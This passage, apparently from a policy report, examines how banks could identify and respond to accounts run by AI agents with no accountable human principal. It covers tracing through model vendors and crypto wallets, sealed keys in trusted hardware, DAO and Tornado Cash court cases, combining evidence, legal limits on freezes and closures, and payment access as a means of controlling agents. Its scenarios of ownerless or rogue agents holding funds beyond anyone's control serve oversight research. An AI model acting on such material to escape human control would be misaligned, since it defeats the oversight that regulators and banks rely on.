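A successful search ends at a customer account with the vendor. The account may be in the name of a company, a nominee or an invented owner, and the vendor may know little more than an email address and a payment card. If the card belongs to the bank account under suspicion, the search leads back to the bank's own customer, whose name the bank already has. In the consultant's case, the search would identify only the consultant.

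The result can still be useful. If forty bank accounts in forty names lead to one account at a vendor, the bank has good reason to think it is dealing with one operator. The vendor's logs may also contain instructions to the agent, and a long run of sessions without any would add to the evidence that nobody is in charge. The vendor can also stop the agent by cutting off its access to the vendor's model, but this does not make the vendor its principal, just as an electricity company is not the principal of a factory it can disconnect.

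We can conclude less from a failed search than from a successful one. If an operator runs the model on his own computers, the agent never contacts a vendor, so the protocol cannot reach it. Vendors must also agree to take part and keep the text agents send them long enough to search it. Even a willing vendor might look in the wrong place. OpenAI's agents, for example, were running in an internal research network, so a search limited to customer accounts would probably have missed them.

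Suppose that 80% of agents with a principal and 50% of ownerless agents use a participating vendor, and that the search finds 96.4% of the agents that do. The search then fails for about 23% of agents with a principal and 52% of ownerless ones, so a failed search has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 in favor of the agent being ownerless. A match has a ratio of about 0.6, which makes it a little less likely that the agent is ownerless but is far from ruling that out, because an abandoned agent can have a vendor account with a valid card.

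### When a key replaces a name

Unlike a vendor's account, a crypto wallet doesn't need a customer on file. The user's software picks a very large secret number, the key, and calculates a public address from it. The network will carry out any payment from that address signed with the key. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies interact, lists irreversibility and the ability to open accounts and move funds without registration or identification among the features of cryptocurrency that matter for AI. Qu and colleagues add that nobody can disable such a wallet at the network level.

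A signed payment does not show how many copies of the key exist. An agent may sign every payment while the person who set it up keeps a copy of the key. That person could prove they have the key by signing a message with it, but ordinarily nobody can prove that no other copy exists. A wallet that only an agent seems to control is therefore weak evidence that the agent has no owner.

The survey's general scheme helps separate automation from independence. In it, automation starts with a human intention, which somebody turns into a program that then handles its inputs without help. Allen and colleagues treat integrity (the program does what it is supposed to do) and availability (it keeps running, in some systems even when powerful people want to block it) as separate properties. They also remark that many crypto projects are decentralised only in name, so an investigator should look for an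 off switch before concluding that there isn't one.

### Where control may remain

There are several places to look, and different people may hold power at each of them:

| Point of control | What the holder can do | Where an investigator can look |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the wallet's key | Move the money | Payments that benefit a particular person |
| An administrator key | Change or pause a contract, sometimes withdraw its funds | The contract's published code |
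| Hosting and access to a model | Switch the agent off | Payments to cloud companies and model vendors |
| Funding | Start the agent or keep it alive | The wallet's first deposits |
| Conversion to ordinary money | Refuse or freeze the funds | Exchanges and stablecoin issuers |

The administrator key belongs to a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves money according to its own rules. Developers often reserve certain commands, such as replacing the code or pausing withdrawals, for one address. If the code is public, an analyst can see that these commands exist and which address may use them, but not who controls the address. Sometimes the contract requires signatures from several keys, for example three out of five, so no single person controls it. If a contract has no administrator key or equivalent, nobody can change it, and developers call it immutable.

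Funding is often the best lead. On many blockchains, a new wallet cannot make its first payment until someone sends it a little currency for the fee. The ledger is public, so an investigator can trace that first deposit, which may come from an exchange, a business that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Allen and colleagues note that since 2013 the US Treasury's FinCEN has treated exchanges, but not ordinary users who hold currency for themselves, as money transmitters. Exchanges therefore have to know their customers.

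Whoever first funded an agent may not control it afterwards, and a later donor may never have controlled it. Anyone can send money to any address, so if a stranger tops up an abandoned agent's wallet, the ledger will show a funder who has never given the agent an instruction.

Hu and Fangting expect the fight over ownerless agents to move to the services around the blockchain, since nobody can switch off the blockchain itself. Websites could remove an agent from their listings, and data services could refuse to supply it. Issuers of stablecoins, tokens meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, could freeze the ones it holds. These companies can stop much of what an agent does, but they neither direct it nor collect its profits, so a party that can stop an agent may not be accountable for it.

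### Truth Terminal and Spore.fun

Andy Ayrey, a New Zealander, built Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted jokes and odd prophecies on the social network X. It became famous in 2024 as an AI with a fortune. That July the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October an unknown person created a joke token called GOAT, which the bot promoted. People gave the bot tokens, and when the price rose, its holdings were worth more than a million dollars on paper.

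Ayrey, by his own account, reviewed the posts the bot wrote and decided which went out. He also looked after its wallet, and later set up a nonprofit organisation to hold its assets. Headlines about an AI millionaire suggested that nobody was behind the bot, but an investigator would not have needed to trace anything, because Ayrey gave interviews. Payments into the wallet would not have been a reliable guide to who controlled the bot, since Andreessen had paid in a large sum and had no control over it. Ayrey least clearly met the condition of having something to lose, because most of the money had come as gifts.

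Spore.fun is harder to judge. Its agents issue tokens and produce successors, and they run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot look into. Hu and Fangting explain that an agent can create its key inside this environment, so that not even the person who deployed the agent can extract the key or sign in its place.

Trusted hardware of this kind can issue a certificate that a particular program produced a particular result. If the program is public and never releases its key, the certificate is evidence that no human has a copy. An investigator can then verify, within limits, that nobody else holds the key, whereas with an ordinary wallet she can only fail to find another holder. She has to trust the maker of the chip, and Allen and colleagues warn that such hardware has important weaknesses. She also has to read the program, because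 its author may have included a command that lets him collect money or give orders without the key.

A sealed key does not keep an agent running, because whoever operates the machine can unplug it even if they cannot read its memory. An agent on such hardware may also depend on a model vendor, a social network and people willing to buy its tokens. Some of Spore.fun's agents died out under market pressure. According to Hu and Fangting, responsibility for such agents is spread across model providers, chip makers, computing networks and token holders, none of which can see inside the sealed environment.

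That does not mean Spore.fun's agents are ownerless. Hu and Fangting use the project as the starting point of their scenario, in which people still deploy agents and collect the surplus. Spore.fun does show that the technical means to give up control exist. A court might still hold someone who used them fully responsible for launching the agent, but she could no longer direct it.

### A lawsuit posted in a chat box

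American courts have had to decide who is responsible for software that its makers say they no longer control. The cases involved ordinary smart contracts, not AI agents, and the courts reached very different results.

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran a company called bZeroX, whose software let people place leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices. The company held administrator keys to the contracts. In August 2021 it handed control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), later called Ooki DAO. Holders of a digital token vote in the DAO on what the software should do. Kistner told users that the transfer would prepare the project for regulators, because the founders could not comply with demands once they had given everything to the community.

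The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates such trading in the United States, did not accept this. In September 2022 it settled with the company and its founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO for offering illegal trading and failing to check its customers' identities. The DAO had no office or director to receive the papers, so the agency posted them in the website's help chat and on its discussion forum. Judge William Orrick, of the federal court in San Francisco, first had the agency also serve the two founders, because they were token holders it could identify. In December 2022 he ruled that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group of people acting for a common purpose, and that the agency had served it properly.

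Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment. He ordered the DAO to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and told it to take down its website. The order also covered the companies that hosted the site and registered its address. Hu and Fangting expect others to target intermediaries in much the same way.

The court ruled against the organisation without a list of its members, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to hold a group accountable when its members are unknown. However, only outside groups had argued the other side, in written briefs, and a default judgment from a single trial court does not bind other judges. The ruling also left open which token holders would have to pay if the DAO did not.

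Other courts have begun to look at that question. In March 2023, in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a federal judge in San Diego ruled on a claim by customers who had lost money when a thief robbed the same project. He allowed them to argue that the token holders were partners in an ordinary partnership, in which each partner can be liable for all its debts. In November 2024 a judge in San Francisco allowed a similar argument against large investors in another DAO, Lido. Both early rulings decided only that the claims could go ahead. If the argument succeeds, people with voting tokens will have a strong reason to find out what their software is doing.

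### Code that nobody can own

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that mixes many people's cryptocurrency and pays it out to new addresses, so that outsiders cannot easily connect a deposit with a withdrawal. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six people who had used the software sued. The federal appeals court in New Orleans decided their case, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, in November 2024.

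The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest, so the court had to decide whether the contracts were property. In 2020 the developers had given up their power to change the main ones, after a public procedure with more than 1,100 participants. The judges reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can keep others out. Nobody, including the developers, could change these contracts, remove them or keep anyone out of them. The court held that they were not property, so the Treasury had no authority to block them. It did not extend this reasoning to contracts that someone could still change.

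The two decisions are consistent because the courts considered different questions. In the Ooki case, the court considered whether a group of people could be a defendant, while in *Van Loon* the court considered whether a piece of code belonged to anyone. The *Van Loon* court did not rule that the people around Tornado Cash were free of responsibility. The facts also differed, because Ooki's token holders could vote to change the software, so there was somebody to hold responsible for leaving it as it was, whereas nobody could change the immutable Tornado Cash contracts.

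People could still face charges even if the code had no owner. The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025, but that August a New York jury convicted one of its founders, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on the charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. Prosecutors had pointed to the parts of the system that the founders still ran outside the contracts, including the website most people used to access the contracts.

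Neither ruling quite fits an ownerless agent. Human voters made Ooki's choices, and Tornado Cash's contracts followed fixed rules, but an ownerless agent with its own wallet would make new decisions without any human voting on them. A court could not treat the agent as an association of people if there were no people in it. The court might still regard the wallet's contents as property that the authorities can seize, because bitcoin and stablecoins, unlike an immutable contract, can be owned and spent. But to seize them, the authorities would need the key or the help of a company that can freeze them.

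Much therefore depends on where the money leaves the blockchain. To get dollars into a bank, the agent needs an account at an exchange or a bank in someone's name. The bank can ask the customer where the money came from and who holds the key, and can ask her to send back a small sum from the wallet at a moment the bank chooses. Ayrey could presumably have done that, but someone who had merely lent her name to a Spore.fun agent could not, unless the agent cooperated. The bank should therefore ask her by telephone and give her little time to pass the request on.

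## Combining the evidence and choosing a response

A bank that ran every test on every customer would spend most of its effort on people who plainly run their own accounts. It can start with inexpensive tests that customers never notice, and save the intrusive ones for accounts still in doubt. It then has to decide how much several weak signs prove together, and what it may lawfully do in response.

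### An order for the tests

| Step | What the bank does | What the customer notices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads its own records: what the customer declared, whether software seems to make the payments | Nothing |
| 2 | Looks for traces of an owner over the past year, and for anyone who takes money out | Nothing |
| 3 | Searches outside records, such as company registers, death records and agent credentials | Usually nothing |
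| 4 | Requests missing papers and calls the person on file about recent payments | A letter and a short call |
| 5 | Asks that person to pause the software at a moment the bank picks | An hour's interruption |
| 6 | Requires a meeting in person, or holds payments | Travel, late fees, lost trade |

The bank should run a test earlier if that test alone could settle the matter. A match with a death record is more useful than months of watching for traces, so the bank should look for one early even if the search costs money. Tracing an agent through the company that supplies its AI model comes after all six steps, because only an authorised body such as the police could request the trace.

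### Four accounts

A bank might have the following four customers. The first is a manufacturer whose software runs its treasury. The second is a retired surveyor who set up an AI agent to trade shares and died in March without telling his daughter about the account. The third is a shell company, which has no real business of its own. Its director lends her name for a monthly fee, while a man abroad logs in and types the payments. The fourth is a novelist who writes under a pen name and keeps her savings in a foreign trust for privacy. The trustee, a law firm in that country, has given her access to the trust's account but takes weeks to send anyone a copy of the trust deed.

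| | Manufacturer | Surveyor | Shell company | Novelist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does software make the payments? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Has the bank verified an owner? | Yes | Yes, years ago | Yes, the nominee | No |
| Are there traces of an owner? | A few | None since March | Many, left by the man abroad | Many |
| Can the person on file explain last week's payments? | Yes | No answer | No | Yes |
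| Can that person stop them? | Yes | No answer | Only by asking the man abroad | Yes |
| Is there an accountable principal? | Yes | No | None found so far | Yes |

The automation marker is right about the surveyor and the novelist and wrong about the other two. The ownership search is right only about the manufacturer. It wrongly passes the surveyor and the nominee, and it wrongly fails the novelist, who is alive, reachable and in charge of her own money. The telephone call sorts all four correctly. These accounts are deliberately awkward, so the tally doesn't measure how often each test fails in practice, but it shows why a bank should not decide a case by a cheap test.

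### One combination in numbers

Suppose the bank has 10 million accounts and 100 of them have no accountable principal, so the odds for any one account start at about 1 to 100,000. One account shows four signs, with these assumed likelihood ratios:

| Sign | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the account is unaccountable, after this sign |
|---|---|---|
| Software makes the payments | 2 | 1 in 50,000 |
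| The bank cannot verify an owner | 20 | 1 in 2,500 |
| No trace of an owner for a year | 19 | 1 in 133 |
| Nobody meets the bank's challenge | 50 | 28% |

The challenge is a call about recent payments and a request to pause them. The ratio for silence is the ceiling from the earlier calculation. If the four signs are independent, the bank can multiply:

odds = (1 / 100,000) × 2 × 20 × 19 × 50 = 0.38

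probability = 0.38 / 1.38 ≈ 28%.

Counting accounts gives the same answer. Suppose the four signs appear independently on 50%, 3%, 5.2% and 2% of lawful accounts. About 156 of the 10 million lawful accounts then show all four. If 60 of the 100 unaccountable accounts also do, they make up 60 of the 216 accounts with all four signs, or 28%.

The result depends heavily on the starting odds, which nobody knows. The same evidence gives a probability of 79% if the starting odds are 1 to 10,000, but under 4% if they are 1 to 1,000,000.

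### Signs with a common cause

When lawful customers show these signs, they tend to show several at once. An owner who spends a year in hospital leaves no traces, misses the bank's call and lets her company's papers lapse. A bank that multiplies the likelihood ratios for all three signs counts her hospital stay three times.

Suppose that 20% of the lawful owners who have been silent for a year fail the challenge, instead of 2%. For a silent account, a failed challenge then has a ratio of 5, not 50. The automation marker adds no further evidence, because only software or a standing order could have kept making payments for a year without any act by an owner. The combined ratio falls from 38,000 to 20 × 19 × 5 = 1,900, and the probability falls to about 2%. Roughly 3,100 lawful customers now show all four signs, instead of 156.

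| | With the automation marker | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| All signs independent | 28% | 16% |
| Silent owners often fail the challenge, and silence implies automation | 2% | 2% |

The marker therefore raises the estimate only if the bank wrongly treats the signs as independent. Shared causes can also raise an estimate if the signs cluster on unaccountable accounts and are unrelated elsewhere. That cannot happen with the silence and the failed challenge here, because their ratios already assume that every unaccountable account shows both.

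A single score has a worse defect, which is that the surveyor's account and the shell company's would both score low. The surveyor's account shows three of the four signs, but the bank did verify its owner. On these assumptions a verified owner has a ratio of 0.41, since it appears on 40% of unaccountable accounts and 97% of the others. Even if the signs were independent, his account would score about 0.8%. The shell company's would score lower still, because a person types its payments, its owner is on file, its user is active and its director answers the telephone.

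The score misleads because an accountable principal has to meet all four conditions, so a valid passport cannot compensate for the owner having died. A bank should use the score to decide whom to ask, and then judge identity, legal reach, control and exposure to loss separately. Calling every customer with either an unverifiable owner or a silent year would mean about 800,000 calls, which is more than the bank can make. Requiring both signs would cut that to about 16,000, but would miss the surveyor and the nominee. Specific searches, such as checking death records for people and counting unrelated directorships for companies, help with those two cases.

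### Matching the response to the evidence

Each step up in the severity of the response prevents some extra harm, *B*, if the account is unaccountable, and does some extra harm, *C*, to a lawful customer if it is accountable. The step is worth taking if the probability that the account is unaccountable exceeds *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Invented figures show how far apart the thresholds can be. If a call costs a lawful customer $10 worth of trouble and prevents an average of $1,000 of harm on an account with no accountable principal, the bank should call when the probability of such an account reaches 1%. If a hold costs the lawful customer another $300 and prevents another $3,000 of harm, its threshold is 9%. Closing the account after a hold has already stopped the money might prevent only another $1,000 of harm and cost a lawful business another $3,000, so its threshold is 75%. At 28% the bank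 would hold the payments, which could leave a customer unable to pay her staff this week, and at 2% it would only call. The bank's choice therefore depends on the assumption about independence.

| Response | When it fits | For the four accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Any unexplained sign | All four, though the manufacturer only once |
| Limit, for example with a daily cap | The person on file is slow or vague | The novelist, if large sums move before the deed arrives |
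| Hold | Nobody can explain or stop the payments | The surveyor, while the bank looks for an executor |
| Report | The bank suspects a crime | The shell company, if its payments look like laundering |
| Close | The search for a principal has failed and the customer has had a fair chance to answer | The shell company, if the man abroad stays hidden |

Unlike the other responses, reporting depends on whether the activity may be unlawful. The law firm Orrick explains in *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) that an American bank must file a suspicious activity report only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect unlawful activity. A dead man's agent that buys index funds breaks no obvious law, so the bank could be almost certain that nobody is in charge and still have nothing to report. It might, however, have to report the manufacturer for paying a bribe.

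### What a bank may say to the customer

Once a bank has filed a report, it must not let the subject know. Bankers have sometimes taken this to mean that they should say nothing, which would rule out talking to the customer, the most useful test. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four American banking regulators on 2 September, explains that confidentiality covers the report and anything that would reveal its existence, but not the underlying facts. A bank may ask what a payment was for or where the money came from, warn a customer that she may be acting as a money mule, and tell her that suspected fraud may be the reason for a delay, a restriction or a closure. This holds even if an alert customer could guess from the conversation that the bank has filed a report.

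In Britain, the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, Section 333A* makes it a crime for people in regulated businesses to tip someone off. They commit the offence if they disclose that someone has made a report, or that an investigation is under way or being considered, and the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. The maximum sentence is two years. The Court of Appeal first considered the offence in 2026, in the case of William Osmond, a solicitor who had told his client that investigators were looking into a property purchase. According to Burges Salmon's *Court of Appeal clarifies scope of POCA “tipping off” offence*, the court held that prosecutors need not show that the disclosure damaged the investigation. The law firm adds that the offence requires neither intent nor recklessness, so a person could commit it through a clumsy phone call.

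The European Union's ban covers an earlier stage. *Prohibition of disclosure* (2024), an article of the EU regulation that applies from July 2027, bars a bank from telling a customer that it is assessing whether her transactions are suspicious, even if it never files a report.

All this favours routine questions. If a bank calls only the customers it suspects, the call reveals its suspicion. If it instead asks a random selection of customers the same questions every month, a suspect who gets a call can't tell from it that they are suspected. The bank also learns how often ordinary people fail to answer.

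### How long a hold can last

A British bank that suspects an account contains criminal property commits an offence if it moves the money. The bank can avoid this by asking the National Crime Agency for consent first, according to *Guidance on money laundering reporting obligations*. Under *Circular 008/2018* (2018), the agency has seven working days to refuse, and the bank may go ahead if it hears nothing. A refusal starts a 31-day freeze. A court can extend the freeze by up to six months, according to *Extending Moratorium Periods* by the law firm Kingsley Napley.

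According to Clifford Chance's *NCA annual report highlights* (2025), the agency received 872,048 reports and 57,081 requests for consent in the year to March 2024. Requests had fallen by 23%, which the agency attributed to a higher threshold for small sums.

Banks commonly froze all of a customer's money while they waited. The Home Office, in *Exemptions for handling mixed suspected criminal and legitimate property*, pointed out that this cuts customers off from money nobody suspects, and proposed exemptions to let firms release the legitimate part. The case for a partial hold is stronger when an account's principal is merely missing, since the bank may suspect none of the money. The bank could stop the surveyor's agent from trading and still pay the surveyor's electricity bill.

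### When a bank may close an account

For contracts made since 28 April 2026, British payment firms must generally give customers 90 days' notice before closing an account and explain the decision specifically enough for them to understand it. Firms must also tell customers about any right to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial firms. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025) explains that older contracts remain under the previous rule, which requires two months' notice and no reasons.

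A duty to give specific reasons could conflict with the ban on tipping off, so the rules make exceptions. A firm can depart from the rules if it has reasonable grounds to suspect serious crime, or if the customer gave false information and the firm would not otherwise have opened the account. The second exception would cover an invented owner. A firm that cannot carry out the due diligence the law requires need not give any notice.

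That last exception is sensible for an account nobody will explain, but it also applies to the novelist. If the bank treats the missing trust deed as a failure of due diligence, she can lose her account overnight because a law firm is slow. The European Union's *Inability to comply with the requirement to apply customer due diligence measures* (2024) is harsher, requiring a bank in that position to refuse the transaction and end the relationship. The outcome therefore depends largely on how long a bank tries before deciding it cannot comply, and on whether it accepts other evidence, such as a call with the trustee.

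### Closures that hit the wrong customer

British banks ended 453,230 customer relationships in 2024/25 mainly because of financial crime, about ten times the 45,091 they ended in 2016/17. These figures are from *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the country's financial firms. Many of these customers were surely criminals, but nobody has counted how many were not.

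Complaints are a poor substitute for such a count. City AM's *Business ‘debanking’ complaints nearly double in a year* reports that the ombudsman received 3,858 complaints linked to account closures in 2023/24, 44% more than the year before, and upheld 36%. It upheld a similar share, 37%, across all financial products, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Banking complaints hit 10 year high*. If the 36% applied to every closure complaint received, about 1,390 customers would have won, or 0.3% of the 408,218 relationships that banks ended over financial crime that year. The share of wrongful closures is probably higher, because most people who lose an account never complain to the ombudsman. The comparison is also loose because some complaints concern closures for reasons other than financial crime.

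An earlier review, the FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024), shows how such mistakes happen. The reasons in firms' files included vague worries about crime among whole groups of customers and the cost of checking them. Other customers had struggled with information requests that were hard to understand or meet. Charities found that application forms had no place for a role such as treasurer, and some firms assumed that people with learning disabilities could not manage an account. These customers would fail a search for an accountable principal for innocent reasons, and a new rule would make things harder for them unless someone at the bank had time to listen to them.

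American figures are patchier. *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* (Berry, 2026) reports that banks had abruptly closed the accounts of more than 20,000 consumers in recent months, which experts attributed to the banks' response to federal immigration policy. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) describes the case of Kyle Horn, a precious-metals dealer in San Diego. Horn says Bank of America closed his business account with about $50,000 in it, and eighteen months later he was suing to get the money back.

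Horn's case is a warning about holds as well as closures. Part of the FCA's review focused on refusals and closures because firms can reverse suspensions, but the FCA added that suspensions can do serious harm and that firms should investigate within a reasonable time. According to Financial Institutions News, the regulator's priorities for 2026 include avoiding unnecessary or overlong freezes. A bank could give every hold an expiry date and release the money then unless a named member of staff has recorded a reason to renew the hold.

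### Testing a rule without confirmed cases

No bank has a set of confirmed ownerless accounts to test its rule on, so banks have to create some or use similar cases instead.

A bank could create test cases by planting accounts. Suppose it opens 60 with its own money and doesn't tell its analysts which they are. In each of the first 20, staff set up an AI agent that earns money and pays bills, then leave it alone. In another 20, volunteers lend their names and take instructions from a colleague the analysts don't know about. The last 20 have invented owners. The bank's supervisor would have to agree to the false papers, and somebody would have to intercept any report about these accounts before it reached the police.

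The researchers who posed as customers of company-formation firms used this method, and regulators use it too. MLex's *UK banks commit to improving access to basic accounts* (2026) reports that the FCA sent mystery shoppers to see how banks treat people who need a basic account, and rated a third of the interactions poor or very poor. A bank could similarly send testers posing as honest customers with difficult cases, such as a carer or a charity treasurer, to see whether its rule turns them away.

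A test with only a few planted accounts can't measure the rule's success rate precisely. If the rule catches all 20 abandoned agents, its true success rate could still be as low as 86%, because a rule with that rate would catch all 20 about one time in twenty. The people who design the accounts also know what the bank looks for, and may unconsciously make them easy to catch. Hiring outsiders and paying them for every account that goes undetected for a year would help.

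The bank can also use known shell companies as stand-ins. It can take the accounts of convicted nominee directors, cut each record off on the day before the police first called, and check whether the rule would have flagged it. These cases involve real attempts at concealment, but they all came to light, often because a victim complained. A rule that does well on them may therefore do badly on an account that harms nobody for years. Another limitation is that a person was behind each of these accounts, so the activity reflects human habits.

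Every bank also has true cases of accounts with no principal, because customers die and weeks or months pass before anyone tells the bank. Standing orders and subscriptions carry on in the meantime. A bank can look back at thousands of these intervals and measure how soon traces of the customer stopped and how many letters went unanswered. The main limitation of this data is that a standing order never replies to an email, which an AI agent could do.

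The error rate among lawful customers is easier to measure, and it matters more when the odds are this long. In the worked example, about 15,600 lawful accounts have both a silent year and an unverifiable owner. If the bank challenges 500 of them at random and 100 fail, the failure rate is about 20%, give or take four points, rather than the 2% it found among customers in general. The bank could learn from one month of calls whether its estimate should be 28% or 2%.

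The bank also has to write down its decisions so that it can learn from them. The FCA found that some firms had recorded the reason for large shares of their refusals and closures as "other", and that some had not kept the files. A useful record would show which sign started each inquiry, what the customer said and whether the bank eventually found a principal.

None of these tests covers an agent that studies the bank's rule and adapts to it. They also can't show how many ownerless accounts exist, because a planted account only shows whether the bank would find one. The starting odds that an account is ownerless therefore remain a guess.

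### Payment access as a point of control

Some people have proposed using banks' power to refuse and freeze payments as a general means of controlling AI agents. Denton argued for this in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a 2025 post on Bank Underground, a blog where Bank of England staff give their own views. Governments have tried to control advanced AI through the chips needed to train it, since chips can be counted and few companies make them. Denton argues that payments have similar qualities once a model is in use. They can be measured, they leave records, and most pass through a small number of banks, card networks and messaging systems that can watch and block them. An AI agent may run on several clouds in several countries with no single off switch, but without money it could not do much in today's economy.

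He suggests a two-tier system that leaves people's own finances alone. Agents' wallets would have to be registered, with limits on what agents could buy or how much they could spend. A human would review unusual activity, and authorities would already have the power to cut agents off in an emergency. One advantage he sees is that a government could loosen the limits if it had overestimated the danger.

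Two tiers require somebody to tell an agent's payment from a person's, and a bank cannot do this reliably when the agent works in the customer's own browser. Registration would cover only the agents whose owners are willing to register them. Spending caps and emergency powers hold up better because a bank can apply them to any account without knowing whether a person or an agent is using it. The claim of reversibility is true of the policies, which a government can repeal quickly, but not necessarily of their effects, since a business that misses its payroll during a freeze may not recover when the bank lifts it.

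Hadfield and colleagues share much of Denton's aim. They see limits on payment access as a way to stop agents from accumulating wealth faster than regulators can follow, and they want agreed procedures for freezing the accounts of rogue agents. But they worry that an agent shut out of banks could earn money in the informal economy and keep it in unmonitored crypto wallets. They think extending identity checks across the whole economy would be onerous and uneven, and would rather start by having AI companies train agents to refuse to deal in cryptocurrency unless a human has explicitly told them to.

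Denton answers part of this in advance. Hiring people and buying supplies still mostly involve ordinary money, so an agent with a crypto fortune has to convert it somewhere, and exchanges can check who is asking. Even decentralised networks tend to develop large hubs. He acknowledges that this argument is about the present, and it weakens as more cloud companies and freelancers accept stablecoins. Training models to refuse also has a gap, because anyone who runs a downloadable model can train the refusal out, and an agent whose owner has vanished may be running on such a model.

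How much displacement matters depends on whether banks restrict all automated agents or only those without an accountable principal. Suppose a million lawful agents use banks, along with 100 that have no accountable principal. If strict caps on all agents drive 5% of the lawful ones to cryptocurrency, 50,000 accountable customers move to a place with less oversight, where their presence makes any agent without a principal harder to identify. If banks instead require a reachable human and don't restrict automation, most lawful agents have no reason to leave. Some of the 100 will leave anyway, but an exchange that also checks for a reachable human when they convert their money would have far fewer lawful agents to sort through.
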